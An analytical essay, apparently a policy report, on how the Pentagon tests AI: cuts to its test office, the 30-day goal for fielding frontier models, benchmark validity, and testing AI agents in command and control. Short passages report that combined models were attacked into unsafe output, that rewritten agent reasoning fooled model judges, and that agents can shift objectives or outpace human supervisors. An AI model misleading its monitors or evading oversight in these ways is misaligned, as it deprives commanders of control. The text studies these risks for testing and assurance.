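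In his memo, Hegseth gave efficiency as the reason. He cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. In a speech that November he defended a wider overhaul of procurement on the grounds that troops also run risks while they wait for new equipment. Some trimming of the list was surely justified, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office removed others because it decided that they no longer needed oversight, which could reflect either a fair judgement about risk or a shortage of staff. The public accounts do not show how many programmes left for each reason. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth about this in August 2026, in a letter released by Warren's office (2026).

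GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They lacked expertise in electronic warfare, where the Defense Science Board had already found adaptive AI especially hard to test. The end of contractor support also disrupted their access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the database.

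The officers told GAO that the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented shortfalls had increased. Military Times points out that GAO did not identify a fielded system with a problem that the office had missed. That is a fair caution, but an office with fewer experts is also less likely to find such problems.

The office gives the least attention to fast-moving projects. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave it $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding that skips many of the usual steps. By February 2026 the office's list included 15 of the roughly 110 projects on this route. Action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these projects.

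### Three people for responsible AI

The manual refers testers to a responsible-AI toolkit managed by a second office, that of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Under the manual, that officer is also expected to issue guidance on testing AI. The work falls largely to a Responsible AI Division, which had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), which summarises a GAO audit published that October. Of 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 remained incomplete in April 2026. The working council meant to let the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter when it resumed.

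Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority, and that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. This put the people who write guidance on testing AI closer to those who develop new technology, whereas in 1983 Congress had moved oversight of operational testing away from developers. The comparison is imperfect because the AI officer promotes AI as well as setting rules for it.

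GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

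GAO selected only ten of the 378 projects that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, so the sample cannot show how common these answers are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, which are nonbinding guidance from a 2021 memo. The answer about monitoring is still worrying, because the operational test manual requires the test strategy to include a monitoring plan, and an official with such a plan would presumably know about it. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs.

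### The test reports behind a login

Outsiders have also lost the easiest way to check the test office's work, which was to read its unclassified annual reports summarising what it found in each major programme. In July 2026 DOT&E's *Publications* page still listed these reports going back to 2000. On 30 July the Director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to them, according to a Pentagon statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now officially need a military access card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check.

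POGO, a group that investigates government waste, compared the page with an archived copy from May and found that the menu of annual reports was gone. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Pentagon took down the pages leading to the reports, but that many of the documents still opened for anyone with the direct link.

The Pentagon said it restricted the old reports because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real concern, since a program can compare 25 years of reports much faster than an analyst can. But the reports had been public for years, so any foreign intelligence service that wanted them has had time to download them. Restricting them now mostly affects people who did not keep copies, such as journalists, researchers and voters.

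The law also requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report with no restrictions on its distribution, and POGO cites another statute that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes the restriction as contrary to those obligations. Warren and Norcross asked for an explanation by 26 August and for the immediate return of the reports.

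## Language models that must be fielded within 30 days

The operational test manual leaves out generative AI, which is the kind the Pentagon is trying to field fastest. In January 2026 the department set a goal of giving troops the newest frontier models, the most capable language models on the market, within 30 days of public release. In that time, testers can put thousands of questions to a model but can't easily find out whether a headquarters works better with it.

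### What the January strategy requires

The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January, directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a delivery schedule with vendors so that the Pentagon can deploy their newest models "within 30 days of public release". The memo does not require every unit to have every model by day 30, but it makes the schedule "a primary procurement criterion", so a vendor that cannot keep to it will struggle to sell to the Pentagon. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the 30-day aim with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud.

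The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The board cannot waive the law that requires major weapon programmes to finish an operational test before full-rate production. It could presumably waive the Pentagon's own test rules, which are probably the only ones that apply to a commercial chatbot subscription. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board and also oversees the office that delivers the models, so the same official is responsible for delivering them quickly and for decisions to skip tests. The board's waivers do not appear to be public.

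The strategy requires the AI office to track "usage and mission impact", and these metrics will be the main basis for later funding. A good mission-impact metric would be a measure of effectiveness. But the memo's only "primary" criteria before a purchase are the 30-day schedule and benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning. They do not include how well a model does military work. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth on the metrics for deployment speed: "These will become the new benchmarks for programs across the department."

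### What the June memorandum adds

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It directs national security agencies to make frontier models available "without delay" and makes assurance one of its four pillars. The AI they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must apply "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. War on the Rocks reports that the memorandum sets a one-month deadline for new models, but the public text contains no such deadline, although it calls for a classified annex.

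Two of its provisions matter most for testing. The first requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps keep test results applicable to the fielded version, since they become unreliable if a vendor silently updates the model. However, an official under pressure to keep to a 30-day schedule may approve an update that nobody has tested.

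The second provision gave the Secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard test methods. The methods go first to two White House officials for review and are then published "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn whether they were submitted on time. The memorandum also asks for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

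A War on the Rocks article objects that the memorandum names no office and directs no funding for the assurance work. The objection holds for running the tests but not for writing the test methods. The same article reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI staff began building clearer test processes in spring 2026, then lost people to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order.

### What has happened since

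The Pentagon's main outlet for these models is GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its model would follow. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a launch date that later slipped. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both models went live on 31 August, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement. Connecting a new vendor presumably takes longer than updating a model already on the portal, so this does not show that the 30-day aim is impossible, but it does suggest that the Pentagon is some way from meeting it routinely.

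Both products had cleared Impact Level 5, a security rating for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. The rating covers whether documents are safe on the system, so a model can pass and still give a logistics officer the wrong fuel figure.

The strategy also called for first demonstrations of its priority projects within six months. War on the Rocks wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. In November the Pentagon renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Its mission stays the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Experts quoted in Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) urged the office to share as much with the public as it used to. A bipartisan Senate bill would require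 new reporting about large AI contractors, but its guidance for them would be voluntary, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

A dispute over vendors' usage limits has complicated testing too. The strategy calls for contracts that permit "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted terms barring the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed. A district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August. Former officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider a later decision, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*.

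Whoever wins, a system that changes from Claude to another model needs new test evidence, because the old results describe a different model. War on the Rocks adds that the Pentagon now favours vendors with fewer restrictions but lacks the capacity to check independently what they deliver. A vendor's ban on certain uses is a crude safeguard, but a buyer that removes it depends more on its own tests to learn where the model fails. The June memorandum lets agencies make exceptions for "test and evaluation arrangements", so testers could still use an excluded vendor's model as a comparison.

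### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark consists of a set of tasks, a scoring rule, and a claim about the ability the score represents. Anyone can check the tasks and scoring rule by reading the questions and recalculating the score. Construct validity is whether the claim is justified. The claim may fail because the test leaves out part of the ability, as a written driving test leaves out steering, or because it rewards something else, such as having seen the answers.

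Both can happen even when the tasks come from real work. SWE-bench asks models to fix real software problems, and CSIS, in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, praises its close link to economic value. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describe an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

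The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems the auditors chose because they looked suspicious. If every other problem were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems would be faulty, or 16%. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark, so it had an interest in the finding. Still, an error rate of 16% is larger than the gap between many leading models. The errors went unnoticed even though a computer can test these answers by running them, which is not possible with an order for a river crossing.

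Few researchers are working on benchmarks for military language models. CSIS searched a preprint archive and found that studies of language-model benchmarks grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, of which about 2% concerned defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity. The count shows how little military work the benchmarks cover, but it doesn't measure whether the existing ones are valid.

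### From a doctrine quiz to better orders

Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 multiple-choice questions about army doctrine correctly, each with four options. (The numbers are invented.) The score is 90%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points if the questions are a random sample of doctrine. The model may have guessed some of the answers. If it either knows an answer or picks at random, and k is the share it knows:

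0.90 = k + (1 − k)/4, so k ≈ 0.87

The model answered 450 of the 500 questions correctly, but about 17 of those were lucky guesses on the 67 questions it couldn't otherwise answer, which leaves 433. If 100 of the questions were also in its training data and it got all of those right, its score on the rest would be 350 out of 400, or 87.5%. Both corrections are small, so the model does seem to recognise correct doctrine among three wrong answers, which would make it a decent study aid for a cadet.

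Unlike answering a multiple-choice question, writing an order requires the staff to decide what the commander wants, which of fifty reports matter, and which company crosses first, then keep the times, places and unit names consistent over many pages. Suppose an order contains 40 details that must all be right. If each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole order would be correct 1.5% of the time. At 99% per detail, it would be correct 67% of the time. These figures are not forecasts, because real errors tend to cluster and staff would catch some of them. Still, a score that sounds excellent on a quiz would be poor for the separate details of an order.

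To conclude that a staff will write better orders with the model, testers need evidence for each of the five inferences:

1. From component to whole system. The model writes complete orders on the network the staff will use, from the maps and reports they will have. Experienced officers grade the orders without knowing who or what wrote them, and the testers check how often two graders agree.
2. From test conditions to field conditions. Some reports arrive late or contradict each other, the connection drops, and the enemy plants false information.
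3. From system output to human-machine team. Staffs of similar skill write orders with and without the model, and the testers draw lots to decide who gets it. They plant a few errors in the model's drafts and count how many the staff correct.
4. From team output to mission result. Subordinate units carry out the orders in an exercise against an opposing force. The testers record which units reach the right place on time and whether the brigade achieves the commander's aim.
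5. From tested version to fielded version. The testers repeat enough of this on the model now in use to show that the earlier results still hold.

The fourth step can reverse a result from the third. Suppose a staff using the model finishes an order in three hours instead of five, but the order is longer and vaguer, so each of four companies spends an extra 45 minutes working out what to do. The staff saves two hours, but the companies lose three in total. Testers who stopped timing when the staff sent the order would count this as a success.

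### Who should write the test?

The Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks supplied by vendors, which War on the Rocks calls "rent-a-bench". Vendors know their models well and can test them before release, so their scores are ready when a model is released. They also choose which scores to publish. New contract guidance described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* lets officials ask vendors about their evaluations, but only to judge whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, not whether it is useful to a military staff.

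CSIS proposes a Defense Benchmarking Suite that universities, non-profits, companies and government would build together. Its best idea is the uplift study, which tests people and AI as a team by comparing the same task with and without AI help. CSIS wants militaries to judge models as they would junior staff officers, by how well they interpret the commander's intent and handle ambiguity. Yet the existing benchmark it cites as promising tests language models alone, using international crises to measure whether they lean toward escalation or cooperation. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether an officer would accept or reject a model's aggressive suggestions.

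The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, recommends building testing into procurement. Its paper *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for a central store of benchmarks, tests before a contract is awarded, attacks by an internal red team (people who try to make the model fail), further tests after fielding, and measures of how people and models work together. This is the broadest of the proposals, and the Pentagon would lead the tests instead of leaving them to vendors, as in a pilot it began with the company Scale AI in February 2024. However, the paper also recommends a military version of a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, which would have the same weaknesses as the doctrine quiz.

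The FAS memo's proposed budget also looks small. The memo would add $10 million to an existing $10 million for testing and research, but says that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions. The Pentagon has now authorised eight vendors for its most highly classified networks. If each released four models a year, $20 million would allow $625,000 per release, with nothing left for research.

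The fourth approach comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute, which launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as grading models on exclusive data in selected areas. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls the data sequestered, meaning that NIST withholds them. This removes one of the two threats to construct validity, because a model cannot have memorised answers to questions it has never seen. The other threat remains, because a doctrine quiz with secret questions still tests knowledge of doctrine rather than performance in use.

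| Approach | Inference it supports best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-run benchmarks | Tested to fielded version, if the vendor repeats the same tests on each release | The other four |
| CSIS suite | System output to human-machine team, through uplift studies | Tested to fielded version, unless somebody repeats the studies |
| FAS proposal | Test to field conditions, and tested to fielded version | Team output to mission result |
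| NIST evaluation | None directly; it makes the starting score more trustworthy | All five, unless its data resemble military work |

CSIS also recommends wargames in degraded conditions, which would help with the second inference and perhaps the fourth. None of the approaches requires a real unit to carry out an order that its staff wrote with the model. A sensible buyer would first use secret questions to reject weak models with little effort, then red-team the rest, and then run uplift studies on the one or two models that a headquarters might adopt.

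### Evidence that expires

Test results for a language model go out of date quickly. In August 2026, War on the Rocks cited results from HalluLens, a benchmark for invented facts, in which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. It did not name the models or give the test dates. The figures may be accurate for those models but far too high or too low for the ones on GenAI.mil today.

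Frequent model replacement disrupts human studies most. Suppose an uplift study takes ten weeks to recruit staffs, train them, run the trials and analyse the results. If the study begins on the day the model is released and the vendor replaces the model every 13 weeks, the findings describe the current model for three weeks. If the vendor replaces it every eight weeks, the model is replaced two weeks before the findings are ready.

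Within days of every release, computers can rerun stored questions, check that coordinates and times keep the right format, try a library of known attacks, and compare the new model's answers with the old one's. In that comparison, a higher average can hide new errors. Suppose the old model answered 1,800 of 2,000 stored questions correctly and the new one answers 1,840. The score has risen from 90% to 92%, but the new model might have fixed 100 answers and broken 60. If the 60 all concern ammunition tables, an artillery staff has a worse tool than before. Testers should report the broken answers by subject alongside the average.

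Much of the Pentagon's automation so far concerns security approval, which can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes a pilot in which AI agents handle parts of the paperwork. The Army opened its own platform for faster software approval in October, and frontier models will soon help with its security testing, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). If these projects work, they could remove most of the delay that made a 30-day target look unrealistic, but they will not show whether the models being approved help the people who use them.

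Faster software development does not shorten the time people need to gather evidence of how a model performs in use. A staff needs time to learn how a new model behaves, including the kinds of mistakes it makes. Officers have to read the orders they grade. An exercise with an opposing force needs troops and a training area, which units book long in advance. A 30-day trial also cannot show whether planners gradually lose the skill to spot a bad plan.

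Testers can still carry some evidence over from one version to the next. If an uplift study shows that staffs catch more planted errors when the screen displays the source of each claim, that finding probably still holds after the model changes, but a finding about how often the model misreads a map probably doesn't. Testers could separate the two kinds of finding in the assurance case, use automatic tests to check that the new model behaves like the old one on the relevant tasks, and run a new human trial if it doesn't. How much difference to allow is a matter of judgment, and testers should set the limit before they see the results.

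### Is it safer to wait?

The argument for speed is that waiting is also a risk, as Hegseth said when he overhauled procurement. On this view, it makes sense to accept more risk in buying to reduce the risk in fighting. The January strategy applies this to AI: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Each new model tends to be more capable than the last, and the model that stays in service during a long test has faults too. If a test takes longer than the new model's useful life, its results come too late to protect anyone. Users also find problems that testers didn't think of, and the strategy calls for their feedback "within days not years".

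Whether this argument holds depends on how long the test takes and what users notice. Suppose a headquarters writes 100 orders a month, and its present method produces 10 serious errors in them. A new model has a 90% chance of cutting these errors to 6 and a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw that raises them to 30. The vendor will replace the model after six months. Assume also that a proper test always finds the flaw if it exists, and that the headquarters then keeps its present method.

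| Policy | Expected serious errors in six months |
|---|---|
| Test for six months or longer | 60 |
| Field at once; nobody notices a flaw | 50.4 |
| Test for one month, then field if sound | 42 |
| Field at once; staff notice a flaw after one month and stop using the model | 40.4 |

With these invented numbers, even reckless fielding does better than a very long test, which supports Hegseth. But if nobody notices the flaw, any test shorter than about three and a third months, including a one-month test, does better than fielding at once. Fielding at once is best only if the staff can recognise a bad model and are free to drop it. Fluent wrong answers are easy to miss, and a crew may report no problems because it was not checking for them. The example also counts all errors equally. Where one error can kill everyone in a village, the 10% chance of a hidden flaw should weigh much more heavily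 than in the table.

War on the Rocks replies instead that operators bypass tools they do not trust, so a model whose failures nobody has identified may go unused however quickly it arrives. This is plausible, but the article offers no data on how often it happens with language models. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some early users of GenAI.mil liked it for memos and slides, while others doubted its reliability or its value beyond office work.

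According to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, 1.7 million people have used the portal. But this figure counts every unique user since the launch, so it still includes people who tried the portal once and gave up. To find out whether people bypass the tool, the Pentagon would need to know how many return each week, for which tasks, and how much of the model's text users keep in the final document. Even then, heavy use could mean that users trust the model appropriately or that they trust it too much, so somebody would have to check a sample of the documents for errors.

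The new models need different tests depending on the work they do. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT's role on the portal as document-heavy, unclassified work such as policy, logistics and administration. For a travel form or a first draft of a memo, 30 days of automatic tests are probably enough, since a person will read the result and a mistake would do little harm. For orders and targeting, a headquarters could keep the older version, whose faults it knows, until staffs have tried the new one in an exercise. Running both versions would take more computing power and fits poorly with the strategy's goal of rapid updates "across all echelons", but it would also give testers a comparison group at almost no extra cost.

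## AI agents in command and control

A staff officer who asks a language model for a draft order has one text to check. An AI agent built on the same model may search databases, run calculations and assign tasks to other agents before anyone sees a result, so testers have more to examine, much of it out of sight. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a network of such agents for command and control, the work of directing forces towards a commander's aim. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, but most established test methods are designed for systems that behave very differently from agents.

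### Agent Network

According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, Agent Network's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with the US Pacific, Southern and European commands. The project builds on the work of Palantir, the company behind Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates agents. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that units should eventually draw agents from a common network instead of building their own. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026)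 describes a scope running from campaign planning to the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it.

The Pentagon says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. But if the agents find forty possible targets and show the commander only three, that filtering is part of the decision.

The announcement commits the Pentagon to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, to ensure that the network "strengthens mission performance". Supporting that claim of effectiveness would require comparing headquarters with and without the network. The announcement gives no measure, test organisation or date, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any results. The operational test manual offers little help because it leaves out generative AI, which such agents usually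 run on.

Six weeks before the launch, Stanley (2026), whose office leads the project, told the House Armed Services Committee that the question about AI-enabled warfighting was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. He was speaking about AI in general and cited the current war as proof, but the public record of the Iran campaign does not show how much AI contributed. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme was more cautious, describing great enthusiasm for agents across the department but calling it a major challenge to track how each one performs (Defense One, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

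### How an agent works

Imagine that a commander wants to know whether an enemy brigade can reach a river by dawn. A model that answers once takes the question, with any documents the officer attaches, and returns a paragraph. An agent might work like this:

1. It splits the question into parts, such as where the brigade is and which roads are open.
2. It chooses its sources, perhaps a radar track and yesterday's drone video.
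3. It uses tools, for example by sending a query to a database and running a route-planning program.
4. It delegates the fuel estimate to a second agent, which replies in plain English.
5. It combines the answers and reports to the commander.
6. It stores its conclusion that a bridge is down and uses it again the next day.

The output of each step becomes the input of a later one. If the agent misreads the video and concludes that a standing bridge is down, the route, the arrival time and tomorrow's answers may all be wrong. Testers therefore need to judge the whole sequence of actions (the trajectory) as well as the final answer.

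In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how AI agents affect military testing. They took 240 test practices from 26 public documents and interviewed about a dozen people who work on testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

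| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Behaviour is bounded, so a sample can represent the rest | It builds new combinations of actions |
| | Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses its own sources |
| | Connections to other systems are fixed | It gains tools and partners after the test |
| Stability | Repeated trials come from the same stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
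| | Evidence stays current until somebody changes the system | Its memory changes its behaviour |
| | The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities |
| Composition | The parts predict the whole | Agents feed one another text that nobody tested |
| Supervision | A person can understand and stop the system | It works faster than people can check |

### What goes wrong in a headquarters

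Testers cannot try everything, so they divide possible behaviour into classes and try an example of each. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent that allocates units proposes two reassignments. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester might put both in the same class, try only the first, and assume that the second is safe.

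An experienced officer would put these two moves in different classes, so testers could fix this example. Defining classes for every move the agent might invent is harder. With 20 units and ten possible tasks for each, there are 10²⁰ allocations, and whether one is dangerous depends on what the enemy is doing at the time.

An agent that chooses its sources also complicates experiments. Suppose it maintains a map of ships for a naval task group, and the testers jam a radar to see how much the map degrades. The agent may switch to another ship's sensors. The testers can still measure the total effect of jamming, which is what a commander cares about most. But they can't tell how much the lost radar mattered and how much the substitute helped unless they have recorded every source the agent used.

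The same naval agent illustrates the problem with stability. It passes the map from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences, without marking which entries it inferred. The officer coming on duty may read "submarine here" as a sensor detection when the agent only guessed it. These guesses then influence what the agent does next, but because nobody has changed the software, no rule calls for a new test.

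An agent's objectives can also shift without testers noticing. An agent that coordinates several headquarters might issue the same order to move fuel from one brigade to another whether new intelligence justified the move or the agent misread the commander's intent. Testers can ask the agent for its reasons, but a language model's explanation does not always match what produced its answer.

As an example of the problems that arise when agents are combined, Richard and colleagues describe a planning agent that delegates supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions for the same forces. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this fault. Human planners might have noticed it in the conversations that the agents have replaced.

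The best numerical evidence that testing the parts of a system can mislead about the whole comes from outside the armed forces. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which two models each produced unsafe output less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time. The attacker combined the models to cause harm, so the result shows that a large gap is possible but not how often one occurs in a headquarters.

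Supervising an AI agent gets harder in battle, when the commander most needs to do it. An agent that reallocates units might make 40 proposals an hour on a quiet day and 240 during combat, which would leave one officer 15 seconds to review each instead of 90. As with Maven's labels, a high approval rate could mean that the proposals are good or that the officer has stopped reading them.

### Twenty steps at 99%

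If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one error spoils the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For 20 steps at 99% reliability this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% it is only about 36%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

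| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 |

Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion from this that a gain in step reliability that looks trivial on a short test can make much longer tasks possible. But by the same formula, a tester who measures 99% step reliability when the true figure in the field is 95% will overestimate the chance of completing a 20-step task by 46 percentage points.

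The calculation assumes that errors are independent, every step is equally reliable, and nobody corrects a mistake. These assumptions usually don't hold for real agents, so the actual result can be higher or lower than the calculated one.

An agent completes more tasks when it corrects its own errors. If an agent with 95% reliability per step catches and repairs four in five of its errors before going on, its effective reliability is 99%, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. The success rate is also higher when errors cluster in certain tasks. If the agent never errs on half of its tasks and has 90% reliability per step on the other half, its average reliability is still 95%, but it completes all of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall.

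The success rate falls if the agent becomes less reliable during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named the words one at a time and asked for a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect, so it may be weak in current agents. But if reliability fell steadily from 99% on the first step to 95% on the twentieth, the agent would complete about 54% of its 20-step tasks, while a tester who measured only the first step would predict 82%.

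A second agent that checks the first may also share its weaknesses. For example, both may run on the same model and misread the same message. If the checker catches only one in five errors instead of four in five, the success rate in the example above drops from 82% to 44%. Richard and colleagues recommend buying from more than one supplier partly for this reason.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. A commander can learn little about the run in progress from an average over such runs.

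### Running the same task twice

Two agents can each succeed on about half of their test tasks when one always succeeds on the same half and always fails on the rest, and the other has an even chance on every task. Running each task once cannot distinguish them. If the testers run every task twice, the first agent succeeds both times on 50% of the tasks, and the second on about 25%.

An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest is much more useful to a headquarters than one that succeeds about half the time on every task, because testers can list the tasks the first agent handles. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by taking each task's success rate p over several runs and averaging (2p − 1)² across the tasks. The first agent scores 1, and the second scores close to 0 if there are enough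 runs. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so testers have to report consistency alongside the success rate. The paper tested 15 models on two non-military benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases.

An agent can also give a correct answer and still cause damage. It might report the right arrival time for the brigade but write a false position into a database that other units use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends repeating each task and measuring how often every attempt succeeds. An attempt should count as a success only if it leaves the right data behind and causes no side effects.

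Repeated runs also provide evidence on whether an agent that has worked well for an hour is likely to keep doing so. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research group that tests AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the ratio would be about three if the risk of failure per minute of work were constant. The larger ratio led some analysts, including Ord, to conclude that the risk falls as a task goes on.

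Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the data cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works on a task. A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising, because the hard tasks fail early and the ones still running are mostly easy. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests a rising risk for five models in METR's older data but is inconclusive for the newer data, and both results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Until this is settled, an officer has no good reason to check an agent's work less carefully in its second hour than in its first.

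### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them, and they consider the argument the weak part. An agent may have passed its tests, but inferring from them how it will behave in the field fails if its sources, memory and partners have changed. They conclude that published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent plans reliably". They think testers could support narrower claims as the methods mature, and four of these would suit the naval agent.

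The first is a bounded mission envelope. The agent would maintain the map for one task group, in named waters, from listed sensors, and would only give advice. Makers of self-driving cars already define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then sample test scenarios within those limits. The navy could list sea states in the same way, but not every deception an enemy might try.

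Testers could also support a claim that the agent's whole sequence of actions was correct by checking that it consulted permitted sources and never recorded a guess as an observation. Grading thousands of these records by hand takes too long, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which no judge did well on every type of task. In another, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions increased judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. People therefore need to grade a sample themselves to check whether the judge is reliable.

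A third claim is possible when software enforces limits at run time. A separate program checks each action before it takes effect, much as the safety-trip system on the X-62A monitors the aircraft's limits, and could block any ship-movement order that an officer has not approved. As with the dogfighting agents' safety rules, somebody has to write each limit precisely. A program can enforce "do not reassign the screening unit within two hours of the attack", but "do not endanger the attack" is too vague for it to check.

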